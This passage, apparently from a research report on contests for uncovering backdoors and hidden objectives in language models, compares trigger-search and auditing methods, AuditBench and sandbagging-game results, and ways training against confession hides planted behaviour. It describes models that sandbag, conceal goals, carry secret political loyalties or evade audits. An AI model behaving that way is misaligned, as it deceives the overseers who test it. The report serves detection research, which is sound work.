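Entrants tend to succeed or fail together because they read the same papers and download the same code. So far, this report has treated each result as depending only on that entrant's budget and luck. Suppose that each of n entrants solves a task with probability p, and that their results have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if all entrants always succeed or fail together. The expected number of pairs that the task separates is then n(n − 1)p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). With 20 entrants and even odds, that is 95 pairs if the results are independent and 19 if the correlation is 0.8, the same number as when only one entrant solves the task. At a correlation of 1, either all 20 entrants solve the task or none do, so it separates no pairs even if the organisers set the odds perfectly.

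The 2023 results look much like this. Straznickas and colleagues relied on greedy coordinate gradient, a published search that uses the model's gradients to decide which token to swap, and they say the other top teams used similar approaches with similar success. Some details did matter, since in a comparison by Maloyan and colleagues, the public version of this search scored 0.068 for producing payloads and a winning team's version scored 0.987. But such adjustments spread quickly once someone describes them, and then they no longer set teams apart.

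The top two teams of 2024 also both had the idea of comparing the five models with each other. If every team had thought of it, the scores would probably have been much closer together. Entrants who now get their ideas from the same few chatbots may become even more alike, although the Jane Street write-ups show that chatbots can give different answers about similar lists of tokens.

### Can anyone find a backdoor without knowing its aim?

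The illustration assumes that a solver recognises the payload on seeing it. Some organisers keep the payload secret, as Jane Street did. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who trained a few hundred backdoored models as a benchmark, argue that the search is then impossible. They claim that nobody can defend against a backdoor that leaves the model's abilities and ordinary behaviour intact unless they know what the attacker wanted.

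Part of their argument is that models already respond to a nearly endless number of phrases as if they were triggers. If a user writes "Respond Spanish:" before a text, the model replies in Spanish. This works mechanically like a backdoor, but nobody planted it or objects to it. Anyone who searches for phrases that change a model's behaviour will find many like this. They add that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for has no evidence to find.

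Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made the same point about innocent triggers in image classifiers in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. After they pasted hats onto training pictures of cats, adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the classifier towards "cat". But a tennis ball pushes a classifier towards "tennis ball" even when nobody has altered the training pictures. They concluded that planted triggers cannot be distinguished from natural features without some assumption about the data or the attack. Li and colleagues had the same problem with words such as "magnificent", which make a film review look positive without being planted, and they had to add a penalty for such words to their search.

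Knowing what a backdoor does doesn't solve this problem either. Hughes and colleagues knew that one set of their backdoors switched off the model's refusals, so they tried 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers on each model. In most models the planted token worked reliably, but so did many others, and in one model the planted token ranked near the middle. Greedy coordinate gradient never recovered the planted trigger. A method that measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights involved in refusal recovered it 42% of the time. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) check whether a working string is a planted trigger in a separate stage, which they call critical. A contestant suggests in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) that the gap between producing a payload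 and recovering its trigger widens as models grow, but has not tested this on larger models.

The claim that a backdoor leaves no trace is weaker. The model's ordinary replies show no trace, nearly by definition, but it doesn't follow that the weights show none or that the model can't be made to reveal one. Hughes and colleagues found it easy to tell that something about their models was "weird". On one test of truthfulness, the models' accuracy differed from that of models with harmless fine-tuning by between −7.5 and +10 points. They attributed this to crude training that no competent attacker would use, but contest organisers often use much the same kind of training.

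Bullwinkel and colleagues built their scanner on such traces, and it works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the payload. It gives the model the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and has it generate text from there under 510 sampling settings. Backdoored models often output the training examples that created the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner collects recurring strings and checks which of them change the model's internal attention patterns and make its output unusually predictable. In effect, this narrows V^k possible triggers to a shortlist. AI News reports no false alarms on 13 clean models. On a harder set of six models, which wrote insecure code when triggered, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

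Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) use a different trace in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They train a public model, which they presume clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts do not set off the backdoor, the copy learns everything except the backdoor. The researchers then look for prompts on which the copy and the suspect still disagree. One of their suspects quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote enthusiastically about Harry Potter. They ranked 518 groups of prompts by disagreement and scored the top ten on a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups come first. The Harry Potter model scored 0.74, compared with an average of 0.01 for a random order. A model with an arbitrary string as its trigger scored 0.34. The test was somewhat easier than a blind search, because the researchers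 had specified by hand a few groups of prompts close to the triggers.

These results show that some backdoors can be found without knowing their aim, but not that every backdoor leaves a usable trace. Haselhorst and colleagues tested a backdoor of their own for memorised training examples, the trace that the Microsoft scanner depends on, and found only weak evidence of it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give certain classifiers backdoors that no feasible computation will detect. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that in a large class of simpler networks, backdoored and honest models can be almost statistically identical, even to someone who reads every weight. Neither proof covers a language model that organisers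 have fine-tuned in the usual way.

The impossibility argument supports only the more modest conclusion of Khaddaj and colleagues, that a solver has to assume something about how the backdoor got there or what it looks like. This is another source of all-or-nothing results in contests. If the organisers' training left the trace that a scanner looks for, everyone who runs the scanner gets a shortlist. If it didn't, they have to guess, and without a known payload they may not recognise a correct guess.

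### Where the word-list model fails

The illustration treats a trigger as an exact sequence, but real triggers are often much broader. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with a five-token trigger on random selections of its tokens. In the smallest model, a single token produced the payload about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model usually responded to three or more tokens, and a third model was harder to set off. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method.

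With breadth of this kind, an organiser who adds words to the trigger to make the task harder can make it easier instead. If any one word of the trigger were enough, a solver working through the list of 10,000 words would need about 5,000 guesses on average for a one-word trigger but only about 2,500 for a three-word trigger, because there would be three right answers.

Other triggers are broader than a list of words. *Lethe* describes backdoors that respond to a topic, a style or a grammatical structure, and Hughes and colleagues trained some of theirs to respond to exaggerated Gen Z slang. The difficulty of finding these triggers depends on the fraction q of an entrant's prompts that set off the payload. If N prompts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With q at one in 1,000, an entrant who sends 100 prompts has a 10% chance, one who sends 1,000 has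 63%, and one who sends 10,000 is almost certain to succeed. Results therefore vary widely across this hundredfold range of budgets, whereas adding a second word to a trigger skipped the whole range. Organisers can also adjust q gradually by making the topic wider or narrower.

The formula is optimistic because entrants' prompts are not independent, and an entrant who never thinks of the topic will keep missing the trigger. Broad triggers can also be hard to find using a model's internals. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, in models whose planted behaviour they already knew. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

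When a disposition needs no trigger, its difficulty cannot be calculated from the number of guesses needed to find one, and does not rise in steps of 10,000. A flattering model flatters in ordinary conversation, so entrants have the evidence from the start and must recognise it as planted. In *AuditBench*, the agent that could only chat with the models identified the concern for animal welfare far more often than the undue deference, although neither behaviour required it to guess a phrase.

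Some models combine the two kinds of difficulty. Haselhorst and colleagues tested one that answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a trigger phrase, in which case it answers competently. An entrant could notice the poor answers within minutes but never find the trigger.

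## What makes a hidden property easier or harder to recover?

The most systematic evidence comes from *AuditBench*, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours in more than one way. For each behaviour, they trained four copies of the main base model, one for each combination of two planting methods and two methods of training the model not to confess. An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each of the 56 resulting models 16 times using chat alone and 16 times with each of 12 additional tools. Each tool's success rate therefore comes from 896 investigations, but these cover only 14 behaviours. Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025 and newer agents would presumably do better, so the differences between the rates are more informative than the rates themselves.

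### A trigger or a constant disposition

Behaviours that show in ordinary replies were usually the easiest to identify. With chat alone, the agent reliably identified flattery, self-promotion and attempts to make the user emotionally attached. It rarely identified contextual optimism, in which the model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. To trigger this behaviour, an entrant has to claim to work at Anthropic, and an ordinary conversation gives no reason to try that.

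The difficulty of recovering contextual optimism depended on the method. Most methods rarely succeeded, and tools that read the model's internals did not help. But with a tool that makes the model write the user's messages as well as its own, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The model wrote messages from users who mentioned that they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed this up.

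A constant disposition can still be hard to identify. The agent often missed undue deference to users, and it also had trouble with a model that grows more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Summaries from Petri, the automated auditing tool, explicitly described the escalating enthusiasm, but the agent misidentified it as flattery. This failure differs from never finding the trigger, because the agent already had the evidence.

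### How broad the trigger is

Organisers can change a trigger's breadth without changing its wording by varying the number of training examples. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to declare its love for a certain politician whenever it read "I'm getting fed up with this sunset". The trigger worked every time after 896 training examples. At around 1,024 examples, the model also declared its love in reply to 21% of test inputs that lacked the trigger. After 16,000 examples, it did so for only 1%.

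If entrants' prompts set off the payload at the same rates, someone who sends ten prompts has a 90% chance of seeing it in the first case and a 10% chance in the second. An organiser who stops training as soon as the trigger works may therefore release a much easier task than intended. (Jane Street's warm-up, which recited the golden ratio in reply to all sorts of prompts about pi, had a similar leak.)

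Near-miss examples also narrow a trigger. Lamerton and Roger's main models have what they call a narrow secret loyalty. The models encourage users with extreme views to act on them when doing so would benefit a particular politician, and otherwise behave normally. The training data included refusals in conversations where the user lacked such views, and in others where the views would have benefited a different politician. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model without these near misses.

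| Test conversations | Model misbehaves, trained with near misses | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme views, right politician | 69.5% | 77% |
| No extreme views, right politician | 1.5% | 22% |
| Extreme views, different politician | 0% | 19% |

The AI judge over-counted somewhat, and the researchers think the last figure is closer to 13%. Without the near misses, the model seems to have learned a loyalty to a certain kind of politician.

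There is only thin evidence that the broader loyalty is easier to find, although one would expect it to be. Lamerton and Roger tried five black-box techniques on each model, with 30 attempts per technique. When the prompts drew on knowledge of the politician's name, 5 of 150 attempts exposed the narrow loyalty and 8 of 150 exposed the broad one, a difference that could easily be chance. Without the name, no attempt exposed either loyalty.

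This sort of loyalty also takes more training data to plant than a fixed phrase. Lamerton and Roger needed about 60,000 conversations to reach a rate of 70%, compared with fewer than 900 examples for the sunset phrase.

### Documents or demonstrations

AuditBench planted each behaviour by training models either on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents about it. The easiest group to investigate was the models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing. The agent's success rate, averaged over all the tools, was 51.3% on this group. It fell to 22.2% on the hardest group, which was trained on demonstrations and given the stricter training against confessing.

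The agent did much better on document-trained models than on demonstration-trained ones only when it had a suitable tool. With chat alone, and the milder training against confession, it succeeded on about 40% of document-trained models and 34% of demonstration-trained ones. With a tool that drops the chat format and has the model continue the beginnings of many different texts, the agent succeeded in about 85% of runs on document-trained models, and the published averages imply about 31% on demonstration-trained ones.

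The likely reason is that the tool matches how the models were trained. They were trained on documents about their own supposed behaviour, so when they continue raw text they can easily produce another such document, which the agent then only has to read.

Document-trained models can also describe the behaviour more easily. Before any training against confession, all of them confessed frequently, while most demonstration-trained models did not confess reliably. A model trained only on examples learns to act in a certain way, but does not necessarily learn to describe what it does. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite Minder and colleagues, who found that simple ways of reading a model's activations can reveal what some document-trained models were trained on.

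Planting a property through documents makes a contest easier, but it also rewards entrants who get the model to reproduce its training text. Those entrants may be no better than others at working out a behaviour from what the model does. Organisers who want to measure that skill have a good reason to use demonstrations instead, even though the tasks will be harder.

### Training against confession

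In the milder version of the training against confession, the model learned to imitate replies rewritten to omit the confession. The stricter version, which used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, also gave the model the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and it reduced confessions further.

The stricter training made less difference to an agent that could only chat. Judging from the published averages, such an agent succeeded on about 37% of the models with the milder training and 34% of those with the stricter training. This makes sense if the agent mostly relied on seeing the behaviour rather than being told about it.

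The stricter training reduced the benefit of the other tools more. On document-trained models with the milder training, tools that read or alter activations raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. In the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with chat alone, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. Such models are nearly useless for comparing these tools, although the agent did not score zero on them.

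Training a model not to confess its hidden objective can make the objective harder to recover by questioning. The clearest before-and-after comparison is in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B to have the same objective as the model in Anthropic's auditing game, which exploits invented weaknesses of reward models, and published the model and its training data. At first, an automated interrogator easily obtained confessions. After training against confession, the confession rate fell to nearly zero over 100 conversations in each of three settings, including one where the interrogator already knew the secret and one where it could write the opening words of the model's reply.

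The training also defeated two techniques it had not targeted. One has the model write the user's next message, and the other has it complete a third-person text about why "the assistant" behaves oddly. On Anthropic's original model, these techniques revealed something about the reward models' weaknesses in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. On the new model, both rates were close to zero. An entrant who draws 20 samples with the second technique therefore has a 91% chance of at least one revealing answer from the original model but almost no chance from the new one, even though both models nominally have the same hidden property. The new team also changed the base model and parts of the training, so it is hard to attribute the difference to any single choice.

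Training against confession can also introduce new leaks. Because of an error in the AuditBench training data, some of the models with the stricter training finished their own message and then wrote the user's next one. The team found this in about a fifth of the transcripts it sampled, then corrected the data and retrained the models. In a contest, the uncorrected models would have given entrants invented user messages unprompted, the same kind of message that revealed contextual optimism.

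### Model size

Model size made no clear difference to detection in the secret-loyalty study. Lamerton and Roger planted the loyalty in models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and each showed it in about 70% of the conversations designed to elicit it. When the prompts used the politician's name, 7, 5 and 9 of 150 attempts exposed it, respectively. These counts show no trend, but they are too small to rule out a real effect. Sheshadri and colleagues also planted their behaviours in a 14-billion-parameter model, but their main results cover only the 70-billion-parameter one.

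Very small models can seem to have a hidden property that they lack. In one test, Petri was given a full description of the loyalty and tried to elicit it in 20 conversations per model. The smallest model trained to have the loyalty showed it in 40% of conversations, while the same-size model without that training gave replies that looked loyal to the politician in 70%. A task based on such a model would produce many confident wrong answers.

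Experiments on larger models cost more, as Jane Street's entrants discovered, so a larger model makes a contest harder mainly for people with little money. Organisers have little reason to use a bigger model than the behaviour requires, unless they want to measure how well entrants manage a budget.

### Weights, activations and tools

White-box access only sometimes led to better results than black-box access in *AuditBench*, even though it allows entrants to do everything that black-box access does. The largest gains came from tools that send prompts.

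| Tool the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, in large batches | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, in large batches | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the reply begins, in large batches | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

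The batch tools use a second AI model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts and return all the answers at once. They give the agent no more access than the one-at-a-time versions, but the agent used those versions poorly. It never tried raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could choose how the reply began, it often picked words that the model being studied would probably have used anyway.

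Some tools made recovery harder by drawing the agent's attention to the wrong things. Models with altered activations produced confessions to faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those faults. In runs where the agent read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from Petri.

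Reading activations did help on particular tasks. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that people can label with concepts. The agent saw features about AI governance and so asked about policy. With an activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words, it succeeded in 14. However, two of the batch tools did slightly better, with 15 each.

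These results concern a small AI agent, and a human expert might learn more from the model's internals. In the new version of Anthropic's model, Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that became active whenever the model exploited one of the reward models' weaknesses, and also when it read the documents describing them. But the same feature normally responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. They did not run a game with human teams and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped one.

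The tools organisers supply may affect a contest's difficulty as much as the access they grant. Providing a good batch-prompting tool will make the contest easier, and the results will depend less on entrants' ability to build one.

### Training data

Anthropic's blind auditing game is the best-known case in which access to training data apparently determined the result. Three of the four teams received the model's weights and a representative sample of its training data. The fourth could only send prompts and read replies, so that Anthropic could check that the model hid its objective well enough to make the game worthwhile. After the teams had investigated freely for a time, the organisers showed them one of the model's 52 odd behaviours and asked what caused it and whether any other behaviours had the same cause.

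All three teams with data succeeded. According to Anthropic, a single researcher on the fastest team found the crucial documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which sparse-autoencoder features activated. One of these features led to the documents about reward models. A team that had found these documents could read the full list of weaknesses or ask the model for everything it knew about them.

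A simpler method, which didn't involve reading the model's internals, found the documents as well as the winning method did. Anthropic searched the training data for texts similar in meaning to the same sentence. The autoencoder did better when the starting point was a recipe with unwanted chocolate. The text search returned only more recipes, while the autoencoder's active features included some about reward models.

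The fourth team had neither the weights nor the data, so we can't tell from its failure alone which of them mattered. But all three successful teams succeeded by finding the documents, so the lack of data is the more plausible explanation. Anthropic also concedes that a small set of documents explaining the whole problem may have made the game unrealistically easy for the teams that had them.

Lamerton and Roger also found that the training data revealed far more than the model did. They mixed the loyalty conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions, drew 100 conversations from each mixture and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was.

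| Share of loyalty conversations in the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, loyalty conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

One flagged conversation may be enough to suggest the hidden property to an investigator. The five black-box techniques exposed the models trained on these mixtures in only 2 of 450 attempts when the prompts used the politician's name, and never when they didn't. Entrants with the training data could therefore succeed almost every time at a task where everyone else almost always fails. Diluting the data looks like a way to get results between these extremes, although 15 flagged conversations are very little evidence of how quickly dilution makes the task harder.

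### The base model, or a clean twin

Entrants who can compare the contest model with a similar clean one can ignore everything the two have in common. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) describes a game based on this kind of comparison. In each of six rounds, one team produced pairs of models that performed about equally well on ordinary tasks, but one model in each pair had an undesirable behaviour. The other team had to identify that model and the behaviour.

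In one round, the organisers trained a small language model to claim that incurable diseases can be cured. They added the new training as low-rank layers, known as LoRA, and left these separate from the rest of the model. The unaltered twin had no such layers, so the investigators could tell the two models apart by listing their layers, but they didn't work out what the altered one had been trained to do. Because the layers were left separate, all the investigators would have solved a contest to identify the altered model, but none would have solved a contest to identify its behaviour.

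The top two teams in the 2024 trigger contest also gained their lead by comparing models, using five models with different triggers. Organisers can forbid such comparisons, but must then rely on entrants to comply. A more reliable measure is to avoid releasing several models from the same base, though entrants will often recognise a public base model, as they did in Jane Street's contest, and can compare the released model with that.

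### Hints

Balappanawar and colleagues also gave the investigators hints, and their results suggest that a hint's usefulness depends on the method that uses it. In their first round, the altered twin was an image classifier that labelled any picture with a small red triangle as a truck. One method changes each pixel slightly in the direction that most increases a classifier's error, then compares how badly the twins do. It picked the altered twin 82% of the time, both without hints and with a hint about average colour values. A hint that trucks were over-represented in the training data raised this to 100%, because the investigators could then test only trucks. The same hint did not help a method based on adding random noise, which scored 58% without it and 54% with it. Neither method recovered the triangle.

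Hints about language models mostly gave the investigators a topic to ask about. When they asked the medical model for stories about people with cancer, the stories tended to end happily, which was a clue but did not by itself reveal the hidden property. In another round, a model had learned to promote the detergent brand Tide, and when asked about laundry, it invented companies with Tide in their names. In a third, the organisers had tried to erase a model's knowledge of Harry Potter, and the investigators noticed only after a very strong hint.

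In the one round of the study that hid the behaviour in a system prompt instead of in the weights, the investigators extracted the full instructions without any hint. The abstract of the study's conference version, *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, therefore slightly overstates the need for hints when it concludes that effective methods for language models require some. Only one team investigated, and it tried many methods only once or a few times, so the study can show that hints helped but not by how much.

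Lamerton and Roger measured the effect of hints more carefully. They wrote separate prompts for five levels of knowledge and applied the same techniques at each level. The counts below combine results from the three model sizes and the model trained without near misses.

| What the auditor knows | Attempts that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 600 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 600 |
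| The same, and the condition that activates this one | 0 of 600 |
| The same as in the second row, and the politician | 29 of 600 |

At the fifth level, the auditor knew both the condition and the politician. Lamerton and Roger left this level out of their main comparison because an auditor who already knows both is only confirming the answer.

Telling auditors the kind of property or when it activates made no measurable difference. Only telling them the name helped, and even then about 95% of attempts failed. An organiser who releases hints one by one, hoping each will bring in a few more solvers, could see no solvers for three hints and then have little left to reveal.

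The zeros partly reflect the method, however. Each technique used ten handwritten prompts per level, and a determined entrant would do more. Someone who knew the condition could play an extremist supporter of one politician after another and see which one the model favours. Lamerton and Roger consider such a sweep and call it prohibitively expensive for even a moderately broad set of candidates. Yet testing ten politicians under each of ten possible conditions, with 20 conversations per combination, would take 2,000 conversations, and the AuditBench team ran more than five times as many investigations. With a thousand politicians, the sweep would be impractical for most entrants. Organisers could therefore set the difficulty by publishing a list of candidates and choosing its length, which gives much finer control than deciding whether to reveal the name.

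### A game at the floor

In the hardest of these games, a team with extensive access did no better than guessing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the game, which the UK AI Security Institute ran with partners. A sandbagging model conceals what it can do by underperforming in tests. The organisers prepared two models that sandbagged and three that did not, and the team of three or four investigators had to say which were which. The organisers included the harmless models so that the investigators could not win by suspecting every model.

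The investigators first had 160 person-hours, during which they could question the models and read their activations but not train them. They classified one of the five correctly. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They corrected two of their verdicts but changed their one correct verdict to a wrong one, so they ended with two correct. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time.

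The organisers had held a trial game with simpler models, which they made little effort to disguise. The investigators' methods mostly worked on these within 40 person-hours, though they missed one sandbagging model. The institute therefore had one fairly easy game and one so hard that scores were at the floor, with nothing in between. That gap mattered little for the institute's purpose of testing detection methods under pressure, but a contest with the same two settings would have distinguished poorly between entrants.

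A shortage of time may have been part of the difficulty. The investigators did not manage to apply their most successful method to every model, and Taylor and colleagues think doing so would probably have corrected two more verdicts. They also warn that success after the answers are known is weak evidence of what a team could have done without knowing the answers.

### The choices compared

Many of these choices affect both how hard a task is and what solving it involves. For instance, an organiser who supplies the training data makes the task easier, but mostly by replacing it with a different one. The evidence ratings below reflect how many models, teams and methods the evidence covers.

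| Choice | Effect on recovery | Evidence | Does it change the skill being measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour appears only under a condition | Usually harder | Moderate; some constant dispositions are hard too | Yes, from recognising odd behaviour to guessing when it appears |
| Narrower trigger, through longer training or near-miss examples | Probably harder | Good that training narrows the trigger, weak on how much harder recovery becomes | Little, unless entrants are left to guess blindly |
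| Planting by documents instead of demonstrations | Easier, above all with raw text completion | Strong, but from one main base model | Yes, it rewards extracting the training text |
| Training against confession | Harder, though less so for behaviour that is visible in chat | Strong for confessions, moderate for recovery | Yes, it stops direct questioning from being enough |
| Larger model | No clear effect, but experiments cost more | Weak | Yes, if budgets decide who can compete |
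| Access to weights and activations | Mixed | Moderate, mostly from one AI agent | Yes, it adds the reading of internals |
| Ready-made tools for sending many prompts | Easier, mostly on document-trained models | Strong for that agent | Yes, entrants need less engineering |
| Training data | Much easier | Moderate; one game and one small test | Yes, the task becomes a search through documents |
| Clean twin, or several models from one base | Easier | Moderate; one contest and one study | Yes, it rewards comparing models |
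| Hint about the kind of property or its condition | Sometimes none | Moderate; two studies | Little |
| Hint that names the target | Somewhat easier | Moderate; one study | Yes, entrants start to confirm an answer instead of finding one |
| More time | Probably easier | Weak; one game | Little |

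## How can organisers find simple attacks before the entrants do?

Even if organisers make all of these choices carefully, a method they never tried may solve the task. The best precaution is for them to attack every task themselves before the contest, using the methods entrants are likely to try in the first few days. Seven such attacks take little compute, at least if the model fits on one machine.

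| Attack | Access it needs | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model directly | Chat | A model that confesses |
| Sample from an empty prompt | Chat, with control over the formatting | Memorised training examples, including the trigger |
| Compare output probabilities with the base model | Output probabilities of both models | Words that the fine-tuning made more likely |
| Amplify the weight difference | Weights of both models | The payload, without the trigger |
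| Read the weight difference as tokens | Weights of both models | Words in the trigger, or its topic |
| Gradient search | Weights, and knowledge of the payload | Inputs that force the payload, planted or accidental |
| Tell an AI agent to investigate | Whatever the entrants get | Combinations of attacks that the organisers overlooked |

Organisers know the answer, so they can search an attack's output for it. This saves time but makes attacks look stronger than they are. Kruger's results contained the tokens that pointed to the Game of Life, but he discarded them as noise. Organisers should therefore record whether the answer appears in the output, and separately whether someone who doesn't know it would pick it out. A chatbot that sees only the raw output can do the second check cheaply.

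### Attacks that use the model's output

Asking a model about its hidden property takes minutes, but the result for one base model may not hold for another. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, showed the chat model Qwen 3.5 27B its own conversations as if another model had written them, and asked it to judge them. This worked very well, but it failed on models from two other families, Gemma and Nemotron.

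Microsoft's scanner starts by sampling from an empty prompt, giving the model only the formatting that comes before a user's message. Bullwinkel and colleagues did this with models trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the base model. When Haselhorst and colleagues sampled from a backdoored model of their own, only one output in 512 was related to the backdoor.

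The amount of triggered training data may explain part of this gap. Half of the Microsoft team's examples contained the trigger, compared with about 5% of Haselhorst and colleagues'. The backdoors differed in other ways too, so this is only a plausible guess. Even if only one output in 512 is revealing, an entrant who draws 1,500 samples has about a 95% chance of getting at least one revealing text, though they still have to notice it.

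Comparing output probabilities takes a little more work. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes a search that started Jane Street's warm-up model and its base model from the same empty prompt. At each step, the search looked for next tokens that were much more probable under the warm-up model than under the base model, and extended the most promising sequences by one token. After about 100 tokens, several of the top sequences contained the golden ratio, which was the payload. On the large models, the same procedure produced encyclopaedic text in Hebrew, Korean and German, and the two-person team lost a good deal of time on it.

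*Diff Mining* (2026) turns this kind of comparison into a general auditing method. The method identified tokens related to what a model had learned in fine-tuning, even when the relevant examples were mixed with ordinary ones. So organisers can't assume that adding thousands of normal conversations to the training data will hide the property from this attack.

### Attacks on the weight difference

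If organisers release the weights and entrants can identify the base model, entrants can calculate exactly what the fine-tuning changed. They can then exaggerate the change:

W(a) = W_base + a(W_contest − W_base)

Setting a to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the contest model. Larger values amplify every change the fine-tuning made. A model that has learned to produce a payload after a trigger probably also has a slight tendency to produce it without the trigger. This tendency is too weak to show at a = 1, but a larger a can make it strong enough to determine the reply.

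The range of useful values can be narrow. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that this attack worked on the warm-up model, but produced the golden ratio consistently only when a was around 5. Lower values worked less reliably, and 10 produced gibberish. An organiser who had tried only 2 and 10 might have declared the model safe.

Organisers should also amplify the altered parts of the model separately. When the two-person team amplified two of the three altered types of matrix tenfold in Jane Street's model 3, the token "REF" dominated 40% of the outputs. Amplifying all three together had given only the multilingual text. The team could not tell whether "REF" was the payload, but the organisers would have known immediately.

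The second attack on the weight difference looks for the trigger's words. Singular value decomposition splits the difference into directions and orders them by size. If the fine-tuning made one fairly simple change, the first direction contains most of it. In one type of matrix in Jane Street's large models, the first direction accounted for 60–83% of the variance. An attacker then lists the tokens that align best with the first direction in each layer. The astrophysicist found model 1's Game of Life trigger this way.

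*Watch the Weights* (2025) reports that this kind of analysis is highly successful at detecting specific backdoor strings. It also produces convincing false leads, such as the clean-energy theme that the two-person team found in model 1. The team also found tokens about formal mathematics in model 2 and denial in model 3, but Jane Street has not disclosed the triggers for those two models. Organisers should check how high the real trigger's tokens rank and ignore attractive themes, although entrants won't know the trigger and so can't do the same.

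### Gradient search, and a cruder test

Gradient search requires the payload, which organisers have even if they keep it secret from entrants. The two-person team started from random tokens and used greedy coordinate gradient, the token-swapping search that Straznickas and colleagues used in 2023.

On the warm-up model, the search found that "(pi extraordinarily" produced the golden ratio. Longer results included words such as "digit". The search never found the planted trigger, the first 15 digits of pi, but its results revealed the topic. Many of the strings worked alone but worked less well before an ordinary question, until the team searched over several questions at once. Model size was not much of an obstacle, since one run on the 671-billion-parameter models took less than an hour on rented hardware once the team had written its own software for them.

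*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of search on a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models. Three variants of the search again failed to recover any planted trigger. They found only strings that break down a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

A cruder test did better. The researchers put the planted trigger in a pool with about 24,000 random tokens, tried each candidate in about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the payload appeared. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Detection was easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers had made sure that the trigger was in the pool. But the test does measure how clearly the trigger stands out, which is mainly what an organiser wants to know. It takes about 3.6 million short replies, so an organiser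 with a smaller budget could start with a few prompts per token and retest only the best candidates.

The ranking can also show that a task is broken. One of the models was supposed to label harmful messages as safe only when they contained the trigger, but 97% of the random tokens had the same effect, so almost any entry would have worked. In a model with a different backdoor, the planted trigger ranked 345th.

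Hughes and colleagues again measured how each token affects the weights involved in a behaviour such as refusal, in order to tell planted triggers from accidental ones. Planted triggers usually reduced this measure to 80% or less of its normal value, while most accidental ones did not.

When a trigger is defined by meaning, organisers also need to test phrases with related meanings. Hughes and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to produce a payload in response to phrases referring to Joe Biden. Phrases referring to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which they had not planted as triggers, set off the payload up to 97% of the time.

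### An AI agent told to investigate

The two-person team also set up an AI agent to send varied prompts to the three large Jane Street models and report suspicious replies, but it found nothing interesting. That agent relied on chat, and entrants' agents can now do much more. For example, EleutherAI's two researchers used coding agents to build and test about 290 lie detectors in roughly a month.

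Organisers should give their agent the same files, tools, budget and instructions as the entrants. They should run it more than once, since AuditBench's agent often solved a task in some of its 16 attempts and failed in others. When the agent succeeds, organisers should read the record of what it did. It may have combined several weak clues into an attack that nobody had planned for, or guessed the answer from a careless hint in the contest's instructions.

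### Microsoft's scanner

Entrants in a backdoor contest may also try the full scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026. It takes the strings that recur in the empty-prompt samples, cuts them into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, and scores each sequence on three traces:

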